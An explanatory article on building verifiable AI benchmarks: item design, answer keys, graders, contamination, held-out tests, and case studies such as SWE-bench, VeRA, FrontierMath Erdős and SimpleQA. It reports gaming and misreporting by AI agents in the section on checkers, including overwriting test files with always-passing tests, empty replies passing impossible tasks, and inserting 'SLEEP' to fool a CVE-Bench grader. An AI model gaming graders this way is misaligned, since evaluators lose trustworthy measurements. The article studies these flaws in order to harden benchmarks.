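# Designing a verifiable AI benchmark: which items to include, how to weight hard ones, and how to keep the answers hidden

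## What a verifiable test battery is

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare what AI models can do. In a verifiable benchmark, every question has a right answer that someone already knows or that events will settle by a known date, and a model's score depends only on how its answers compare with the right ones. This excludes work that some other benchmarks include, whose quality is partly a matter of opinion, such as an essay or a reply to an annoyed customer.

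Two evaluators who grade the same answers this way should arrive at the same score, but the method limits what they can test. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which comprises nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favor what a machine can score, sometimes over what they wanted to measure.

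The field has not settled its vocabulary. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and remarks in a footnote that other people call the same thing a "benchmark". A call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited readers in January 2026 to suggest further terms for its glossary. Four made-up items, one from each family that a battery can draw on, are enough to fix the main terms:

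- Mathematics: What is the smallest positive integer whose square ends in the digits 444?
- Code: Write a Python function `middle(xs)` that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. If the list has an even length, return the lower of the two middle values.
- Factual question: Who discovered the element francium?
- Forecast, put to the model in December 2026: What is the probability that the seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate for March 2027, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, will be above 4.5%?

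### Items, keys, graders and scores

An *item* is one question or task together with the method of scoring its answer. Much of the detailed wording above is there for the scoring. Without the rule about lists of even length, a model could reasonably return the average of the two middle values, and the evaluator's tests would mark it wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task required a script without specifying a file path, but the tests checked for it at one particular path. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working separately should agree on whether an answer passes. The forecast item needs equally careful wording because the Bureau publishes both adjusted and unadjusted rates and later revises its figures.

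The *answer key* holds the correct answers: 38 for the mathematics item (38² = 1,444) and Marguerite Perey for the factual question. The key to the code item consists of tests rather than a program, since endlessly many programs would be right. For example, `middle([7, 1, 3])` must return 3, and `middle([4, 1, 3, 2])` must return 2. Anthropic advises evaluators to also keep a reference solution, a program that passes every test, to prove that the task is solvable. The key to the forecast is blank until the Bureau publishes the March figure in April 2027.

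A *grader* decides whether a response is correct. It can be a program, a person or another model. A few lines of code can extract "38" from a response. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that evaluators typically use this kind of pattern matching to grade GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For code, the grader runs the tests. Names are harder to grade because a strict text match against "Marguerite Perey" would reject "Perey". Evaluators therefore often have a second model compare the response with the key, as they do for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

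An item graded by a model is still verifiable if the model has an answer key to compare responses against. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit that found a model judging responses when no correct answer existed. Such a judge rates plausibility, so a confident, well-formed fabrication can pass. The audit found much the same weakness in graders that check only a response's format.

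The *score* on a single item is usually 1 or 0, but a forecast can score in between. If the model answers 20% and the unemployment rate stays under the threshold, its Brier score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, where lower is better. Models' answers vary between attempts, so evaluators often run several trials of each item, and a model that answers 38 in three trials out of four gets 0.75. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, arranges the results in one table, with a row for each model, a column for each item and a score in each cell. Its table for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, has 134 rows. The headline number that evaluators publish summarizes one row, most often as a plain average.

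A *battery* is a set of items of several kinds that the evaluator gives under fixed conditions and reports together. The four items above could all belong to one battery. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model call tools and work in steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A comparison between two models therefore means little if they were tested under different conditions.

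It also means little if one of them has already been exposed to the items. Evaluators use a benchmark result to estimate how a model would do on new data, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists independence between the evaluation data and the models among the conditions for that estimate. *Contamination*, which is any exposure of the model to test items or their answers, breaks this condition. It can happen in training or during the test itself, as when a web search returns an item along with its answer (search-time contamination). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* counts paraphrases and items from the same source as indirect contamination. If a puzzle site had posted the 444 question as a story problem, for example, a model trained on that page could answer 38 without squaring any numbers.

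The usual protection is a *held-out test set*, a group of items that the evaluator uses only for scoring and keeps away from developers and out of training data. An evaluator can hold back the questions, the answers or both. Withholding only the answer does little to protect the mathematics item, since anyone who sees the question can work out 38 and post it. NIST has begun to run a strict version of a held-out test, and published the programme's road map in July (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, dataset owners submit data that nobody else can access, developers submit their models, and NIST tests the models on the data in a closed environment.

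### Scoring an answer and checking one

Every item in a verifiable battery must be scorable, meaning that the evaluator can score the model's answer. Only some items are also checkable, meaning that the model can check its own answer during the test with the tools it has. These two properties are easy to confuse.

A test problem can be hard for the model to solve but easy for the evaluator to check because only the evaluator has the answer key. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking trivial. Anyone can grade a competition problem with the answer key, or a program with thorough tests. Without such aids, checking an answer may mean doing the problem again. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to verify as to compute.

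Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, define what checking is still possible without the answer key. They study network administration, where a company might run small models on its own machines and send only the doubtful cases to a large outside one. If P(x, y) means "y is a correct answer to x", then a test Q counts as a check when P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y), that is, when every correct answer passes it. An answer that fails is therefore wrong, but an answer that passes may still be wrong. For example, if a model proposes 462 for the mathematics item, the answer passes the obvious check because its square, 213,444, ends in 444, but it is still wrong. A model with a code runner can also try every smaller integer, a stronger check that eliminates 462 and confirms 38.

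How reliable a pass is depends on the check. Masood and Nofal measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was zero for a check that looks for contradictions among network rules, 5.6% for one that compares a translated instruction with the original request, and between 14% and 30% for one that tests templates for log files. The code item falls somewhere in this range. The model can write its own tests and run its function on them, which will catch a forgotten sort. But it has no access to the evaluator's tests, and if it has misread the task, its function and its tests will probably both reflect the same misreading.

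Masood and Nofal found nothing to check in the answers to multiple-choice questions on telecommunications, because every option is well formed and the right one depends on knowledge from outside the question. Their system pools the answers of seven small models, applies whatever checks the task allows, and sends unresolved cases to GPT-5.5. On contradictions among rules, it scored 98.6%, against 84.0% for the best small model alone. On the telecommunications questions, it scored 78.2% against 78.0%, although it sent 16% of cases to GPT-5.5 in both tasks. Part of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 itself, which scored 100% on the contradictions but only 84.2% on the telecommunications questions.

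Checking an answer should require a tool, because a model may gain little from rereading its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models judge proposed answers on nine benchmarks, and measured how much more often the accepted answers were right than the proposed answers overall. When models judged their own answers, the gain was small on every kind of task, and the more accurate models gained no more than the others. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for today's best models.

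Whether an item is tool-checkable depends on which tools are allowed. Masood and Nofal's definition excludes calls to remote services, so a designer who allows web search needs a wider definition that also counts looking something up.

Without tools, none of the four items is checkable, however sure the model is of its answers. A code runner makes the mathematics and code items checkable, but not the francium question, because computation can't establish who discovered an element. With web search, the model can check that answer in seconds. Wei describes the same pattern in BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions can require visits to hundreds of websites to answer, although confirming a proposed answer is often much quicker.

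The forecast remains non-checkable even with every tool switched on. A search in December 2026 might return economists' projections or the odds on a prediction market, but these are other people's forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property. It consists of 1,000 regularly updated questions about events with no known answer when the model submits its forecast. Many of the questions come from public prediction markets such as Polymarket (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). Once the Bureau publishes its March figure, the unemployment item becomes an ordinary factual question, and a model with search can look up the answer. Giving the item to a newer model after that date no longer tests forecasting.

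The families also differ in where the answer is stored before the test and how it might leak. Some leaks don't involve training. NAAIMES lists solution files that evaluators have left in the testing environment, and Epoch AI warns that a model with web access may find the original dataset.

| Family | What settles the answer | When the answer comes to exist | Who holds it | Where it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
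| Mathematics | A calculation or a proof | Before the test | The item's author, and anyone who solves it | Training data, published solutions, web search |
| Code | Tests run on the submitted program | Before the test, once the author has written the tests | The evaluator, as test files and a reference solution | Public code repositories, files left in the model's workspace |
| Factual question | A record, such as a reference work | Before anyone writes the item | The evaluator, and anyone who can find the record | Training data, web search, copies of the dataset |
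| Forecast | The event, as reported by a source named in advance | After the model has answered | Nobody until the event, then everybody | Nowhere before the event; news reports if the model answers late |

Designers who agree on all these definitions still build very different batteries. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. Verifiable items leave less room for argument over scoring, so designers disagree mainly about selection and aggregation. They disagree about which items belong, particularly whether to include questions that a model cannot check. They also disagree about how much weight to give the hard tail, the small share of items that the strongest models mostly fail, once the easier items are saturated and no longer separate those models. Some would set the weights by hand, others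 by item response theory, a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability together. Finally, they disagree about whether to publish the questions, the answer key, both, or neither.

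## The case for items that a program can check: mathematics and code

On the strictest view, a battery should score only what a program can verify. Of the four made-up items, this rule would keep the mathematics and the code and exclude the unemployment forecast. It would also exclude the francium question, because a program can only compare "Perey" with a name that somebody wrote down earlier.

The main argument for items that a program can check is that they cost less to grade. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, wanted tasks that were hard for models but whose solutions were easy to verify, and chose programming because existing tests could verify them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, add that evaluators who rely on human graders, or on agreement among several models, pay again for every new item, and pay most for the hardest ones. Program checks are also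 repeatable. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that the official SWE-bench service runs every submission on the same frozen copy of the code, so a second run gives the same result. Finally, a test passes or fails regardless of how well the answer reads, so a judge's taste doesn't affect the result.

Having experts grade answers can be expensive. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days to grade the proofs that five systems had written for ten problems. One of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked through all ten for $36. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that expert judgments are subjective and that organizers must repeat the grading for every new system.

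### Code: hidden tests

SWE-bench turns real bug fixes into items. On GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code, users report bugs in *issues* and developers propose fixes in *pull requests*. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items. This last filter shows that the tests detect the bug and that the item is solvable, because the developer's own fix passes.

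The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The evaluator then scores the patch in four steps:

1. Restore the project to its state before the fix.
2. Apply the model's patch, then add the developer's tests, which the model has not seen.
3. Run the tests that used to fail. All of them must now pass.
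4. Run the regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass. The median item has 51 further tests of this kind.

A single failure at step 3 or 4 makes the score 0.

The regression tests catch repairs that fix the reported case but break others. Suppose the function `middle` from the made-up code item sorts the list and returns the entry at position `len(xs)//2`, counting from zero. For `[4, 1, 3, 2]` it returns 3, and a user reports that the answer should be 2. A model could fix this case by subtracting 1 from the position, but then `middle([7, 1, 3])` would return 1 instead of 3, and a regression test would fail.

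The model's patch doesn't have to resemble the developer's, which edits 33 lines across one or two files on average. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items. Later benchmarks apply the same method to other material. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other languages, for issues that include images, and for longer tasks, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results on a Java version with the same pass rule.

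### Mathematics: matching a final answer

Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a final answer and compare it with a key. The comparison is easy when the key is 38, but harder when the key is ½ and the model writes 0.5, or when the key is (x + 1)² and the model writes x² + 2x + 1. Evaluators use either a rule-based matcher, which parses both answers and tests whether they are equal, or a second model that compares them.

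Both kinds of matcher make mistakes, and *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often. It pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect response from a pool of 22 models. At least two people labeled every response. Random guessing would agree with the labels 50% of the time. The table compares math-verify, a widely used rule-based matcher, with the most accurate model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

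| Type of answer | math-verify agrees with people | gpt-oss-120b agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Algebraic expression | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% |
| All | 66.95% | 95.85% |

On multiple-choice and text answers, the rule-based matcher was barely better than a coin flip. Such matchers often fail on format, as when a parser looks for the word "Answer:" and misses a correct response that lacks it. The model judges instead often rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the key's, or a correct expression because it was not simplified.

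Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five strong open models had split three to two. The best judges scored 87.9% on it, and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Because 709 of the responses were wrong, a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Math-verify scored 76.0%, ahead of GPT-4o, probably because a strict matcher rejects most responses and most of these were wrong.

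Even the best judge was wrong about 4% of the time on the ordinary set, which can be more than the gap between two leading models. The simplest remedy is to ask for answers that have only one form. AIME, an American high-school competition that many benchmarks borrow from, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999. In the checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tell designers to state the required format in the question. A judge also needs the answer key. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the best judges, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

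### Computing a new key for each test

A stored answer key can leak, so Cheng and colleagues' system, VeRA, computes a new one for every variant of an item. A language model converts an existing problem into a specification with three parts: a question template with blanks, a generator that fills them in, and a program that computes the answer.

For the 444 item, the template would be "What is the smallest positive integer whose square ends in the digits ___?" The generator draws three digits, and the answer program tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until a square ends in those digits. If the generator draws 161, the new item's answer is 119. If it draws 445, the answer program must reject the draw, because no square ends in 445. VeRA also checks each specification against the original problem before using it, so here the program must return 38 when given 444.

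Converting all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into programs that generate new variants cost about $100. Converting AIME problems cost about $11 each. Each run of a program then produces a new variant. Six auditors with PhDs in science and mathematics solved 220 of the competition-level items without seeing the code, and accepted all of them.

Fresh variants also show how much familiarity had inflated the old scores. Across 16 models, average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 84.46% on the original problems to 70.25% on the variants, and every model did worse. The drop was half as large on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. The same procedure left scores essentially unchanged on GSM8K, which is famous but easy, and on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely circulated. Prior exposure explains this pattern better than the possibility that the new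 numbers were harder to work with, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the models date from 2025.

VeRA can also make a problem harder by changing the computation, for example by asking about cubes instead of squares. On 14 AIME problems that models had nearly saturated, the hardest variants cut average accuracy from 84.91% to 58.57%. These variants need more human review because no original answer exists to test the program against. Auditors accepted 1,733 of 2,299 at first and 2,187 after repairs. Some of the faulty questions could be read two ways, and the program had computed the answer for only one of them.

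### Open problems that need no key

Nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem, so it can't be in the training data, on a website or in the evaluator's files. Until someone solves the problem, it is as safe from leaks as a forecasting question, and the evaluator can publish both the question and the grader.

The evaluator then has to grade without an answer key. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, including ten solved ones for calibration, and uses three kinds of check.

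One check is numerical comparison. Some problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute only approximately, such as an integral from physics that comes to about 1.77425. The model sees just the first few digits. The grader evaluates the model's formula and compares it with a much more precise value, usually to 20 decimal digits. For this integral, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

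Γ(¼)² / (8√π) + Γ(¾)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. It matches to 140 digits.

A program can also check whether an answer improves on a published record. In one problem, the model must produce seven rows of six whole numbers, each row rising from 0. Every pair of numbers within a row has a difference, and no difference may appear twice anywhere in the array. The largest number in the best published array is 112, so the model's largest number must be 111 or lower. The grader computes all 105 differences and checks for repeats.

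When an item asks for an object that may not exist, the grader checks whether the submitted construction is valid. An example is a set of three 10 × 10 Latin squares, grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Laying any two of the squares on top of each other must produce all 100 possible ordered pairs of symbols. Nobody knows whether such a set exists, but a program can check a proposed one in a moment.

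GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, six of them previously unsolved. It also produced 16 answers that matched the reference number but broke the rules, for instance by computing the integral numerically instead of finding a formula. With only the numerical check, its score would have been 29. Wang and colleagues catch these violations with a language model, so this part of the benchmark again relies on a judge, which they concede may miss loopholes or reject valid work.

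Adamczewski and Bloom add that agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not proof, and that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which checking a single object cannot provide. An item is also unsolvable if the object it requires doesn't exist. They report the same difficulty with Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, where each problem has its own checking program. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 it removed two because their checkers could have missed correct solutions. It also waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to its headline count, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

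### Formal proof: FrontierMath Erdős

Formal proof replaces all these special checkers with one. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a statement and its proof as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In Lean, the answer to the 444 item would become the theorem that 38² leaves a remainder of 444 when divided by 1,000 and that no smaller positive integer's square does. Lean can also express claims about all graphs or all primes.

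FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of this kind that Epoch AI launched on September 1, 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model passes by proving or disproving the conjecture, so a false conjecture can still be used. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works offline, with a computer algebra system and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

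The grader is designed to guard against cheating by the model. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's workspace, so tampering with the local copy of Lean doesn't affect the grade. A separate program, Comparator, compiles the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly the original statement, with every definition unchanged. It rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

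In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. Two earlier OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture in the collection's oldest problem, from 1931. Erdős had conjectured that if no two subsets of a set of *n* positive integers have the same sum, the largest number in the set can't be much smaller than 2ⁿ. Epoch did not count the disproof because it cost $405.

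A gap of two problems out of 68 could be luck, so it would be a weak basis for ranking models. Epoch's further attempts with Astra make luck less likely, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets, it solved five problems in total, two of them in only one attempt out of three. Although checking a proof may be cheap, producing one is expensive. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

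A low score here can also understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model must translate its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

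The protection against leaks weakens as people and models solve the problems. By October 29, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs, announced by OpenAI on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. None of the models Epoch had tested by then could have learned these solutions, since the latest training cutoff among them was in June. For later models, Epoch can drop the problems whose solutions came out before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. That would leave at most 51 problems for a model trained on all the solutions published by late October.

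### A checker verifies only what it encodes

The main objection to relying on programs is that they can pass an answer that doesn't do what the designer wanted. Zhu and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service work. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged, so the grader checked for that. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the section, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

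Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions that a benchmark must meet. *Task validity* means that a model can succeed at the task only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an answer only if the model really completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never the inputs' shape or layout in memory, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

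Program checks can also produce scores that are too low. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites. When the sites changed their layout, 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section broke, and one leading agent's score was 28 points too low.

Even a formal proof can answer the wrong question, because Lean checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the question that a mathematician had in mind. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. One of the other three concerns the "density" of a set, a term with several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

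Some qualities are hard to check with a program. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and Lean would not detect inadequate citations. Similarly, a software project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test.

Defenders of program-checked items reply that designers can find and fix faulty checks. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which they advise designers to keep agents away from the test files, have people review the tests, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. They also recommend using an automatic solver to prove that each task is solvable, and comparing results with simple baselines. An agent that does nothing is an easy baseline to include, and would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench at once.

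They tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites through known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The grader looked for that word in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5%. In trial runs, agents also passed another check suspiciously often, which led to the discovery that they could reach a server by a shortcut. Fixing the benchmark cut its overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

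The CVE-Bench repairs support the reply, but they also change the argument about cost. When a program grades the answers, the evaluator doesn't have to judge each one, but somebody has to judge every check before the test begins. In FrontierMath Erdős, AI wrote 18 of the 68 Lean statements. Bloom then had to check whether each one matched the original problem, and Epoch was still looking for Lean experts to review them when it published the first scores.

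## The case for factual questions with a recorded answer

Supporters of factual questions want to measure whether a model knows facts, such as who discovered francium, and whether it admits when it doesn't. Mathematics and coding problems don't measure this. People ask models about law, medicine and software, and even a model with web access needs some knowledge of its own. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently.

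Program-checked benchmarks also tend to encourage guessing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and the word problems of GSM8K both give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. Ravikumar also cites an experiment in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, although the problems involved no tools. A designer could penalize wrong answers in mathematics too, but a model with a code runner can check its arithmetic, while a model without search must rely on its own confidence to decide whether to name Marguerite Perey.

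Models that answer more questions correctly don't seem to be better at declining questions they can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how often models that work from retrieved documents decline to answer when they should. Among 20 open models, the larger ones answered more questions correctly (rank correlation 0.60), but size had no significant link with correct refusals (−0.24). Release date had no significant link with correct refusals either, across 27 models. Samples this small could hide a modest relationship, but they give an evaluator no grounds for inferring one ability from the other.

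### Writing a question with one lasting answer

Most current benchmarks of this kind follow SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked human annotators to write short questions under four main rules:

- **One answer.** "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could mean Chicago or a law firm, so the question has to ask "which city" or "which company".
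- **A stable answer.** A question about a television character's partner has to name the season.
- **A recorded source.** The writer links to a web page that supports the answer.
- **Difficulty.** The writer sees four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and keeps the question only if at least one is wrong.

The francium question passes the first three rules but would probably fail the fourth, since Perey's discovery is well documented.

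A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the questions on which the two disagreed, along with those whose sources all came from one website, which left 4,326. To estimate how many errors remained, they had a third person answer 1,000 of these questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of those were grading errors and 13 were the third person's mistakes, which left 28 faulty questions, or about 3% of the sample. One of them asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, and had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015.

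Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found further problems in the original set, which included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. To create *SimpleQA Verified*, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. They then checked the sources of the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) as ambiguous or contradictory. Finally, they cut the easiest questions, which left 1,000.

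Selection for difficulty may explain much of the gap between 3% and 12%. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly. This preference can favor questions with a wrong answer key, because correct responses to them are marked wrong.

Developers still use SimpleQA Verified in 2026, for example in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of large models. Among newer benchmarks, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set based on questions that interest many users, and requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Models have probably been trained on Wikipedia, so a miss is more likely a failure to recall the fact than a gap in the training data. *ListQA* (2026) requires whole lists instead of single facts, and the best of 34 models scored below 37% in the standard setting.

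### Grading short answers with a language model

A grading model reads the question, the key and the response, and assigns one of three grades: correct, wrong or not attempted. Most cases are easy, but the instructions have to settle what counts as an attempt. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified differ on one such case. Applied to the francium question, their rules give these grades:

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
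|---|---|---|
| "Perey, in 1939." | Correct | Correct |
| "I think it was Marie Curie, but I'm not certain." | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Either Perey or Curie. I'm not sure which." | Wrong | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. To search more actively for grading problems, Haas and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each response, at a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with soft refusals, approximate numbers, and long answers with extra detail.

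SimpleQA required numerical answers to match the key to the last significant figure, so the grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 when the key was 8,282. The revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Under the new rule, small counts must generally be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 by about 5%. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. A two-point gap between models graded by different teams may therefore reflect only a difference in grading.

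### When should a model decline to answer?

SimpleQA's headline number is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share of its attempts that were correct. If *c* answers are correct, *w* are wrong and *n* questions go unanswered, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2w + n).

Guessing raises a model's F-score, on average, whenever the model's confidence exceeds half its current F-score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but put the threshold at 50%, which is too high. Answering one more question adds 1 to the score's denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6%, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it was more than 28% sure.

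A fixed penalty gives the designer control over this threshold. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and no answer earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to earn

p − λ(1 − p)

by answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any guess is worth making. The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. A model that is 60% sure of Perey expects to gain 0.2 points by answering at λ = 1, but to lose 0.6 at λ = 3, where it should decline.

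The choice of λ can change the models' ranking. The table adds penalized scores, in points per 100 questions, to results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | −22.6 | −144.2 |
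| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | −14.5 | −53.7 |

GPT-4o ranks second by F-score but last under either penalty because it almost never declined to answer. At λ = 3, Claude 3 Haiku scores highest of the four, although it answered only about one question in twenty correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and beaten all four. A penalized score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the share of correct answers.

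The comparison is also a little unfair, since nobody had told these models about a penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the prompt, on the grounds that no fallible model can be best at every threshold if it has to guess which one applies. (It pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Models don't reliably act on such an instruction. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified with the threshold stated. OLMo 2 declined 11% of them at a threshold of 0.75 and 12% at 0.9, although the penalty had tripled. OLMo 3 declined far more, 88% and 86%, but all 24 answers it gave at 0.75 were wrong. The paper also quotes results for a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the full SimpleQA set. Gemini averaged −0.05 points per question at 0.75 and −1.50 at 0.9, so it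 too would have scored higher by declining every question.

An evaluator can instead ask the model how sure it is. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer, the more confident answers were more often correct, but the models were consistently overconfident.

### AA-Omniscience: a benchmark that charges for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience with λ = 1. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them against current models, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

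The models work without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, though it doesn't state the penalty. The grader can also mark an answer partially correct, for instance when it is accurate but too imprecise, and such answers earn 0. The index is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

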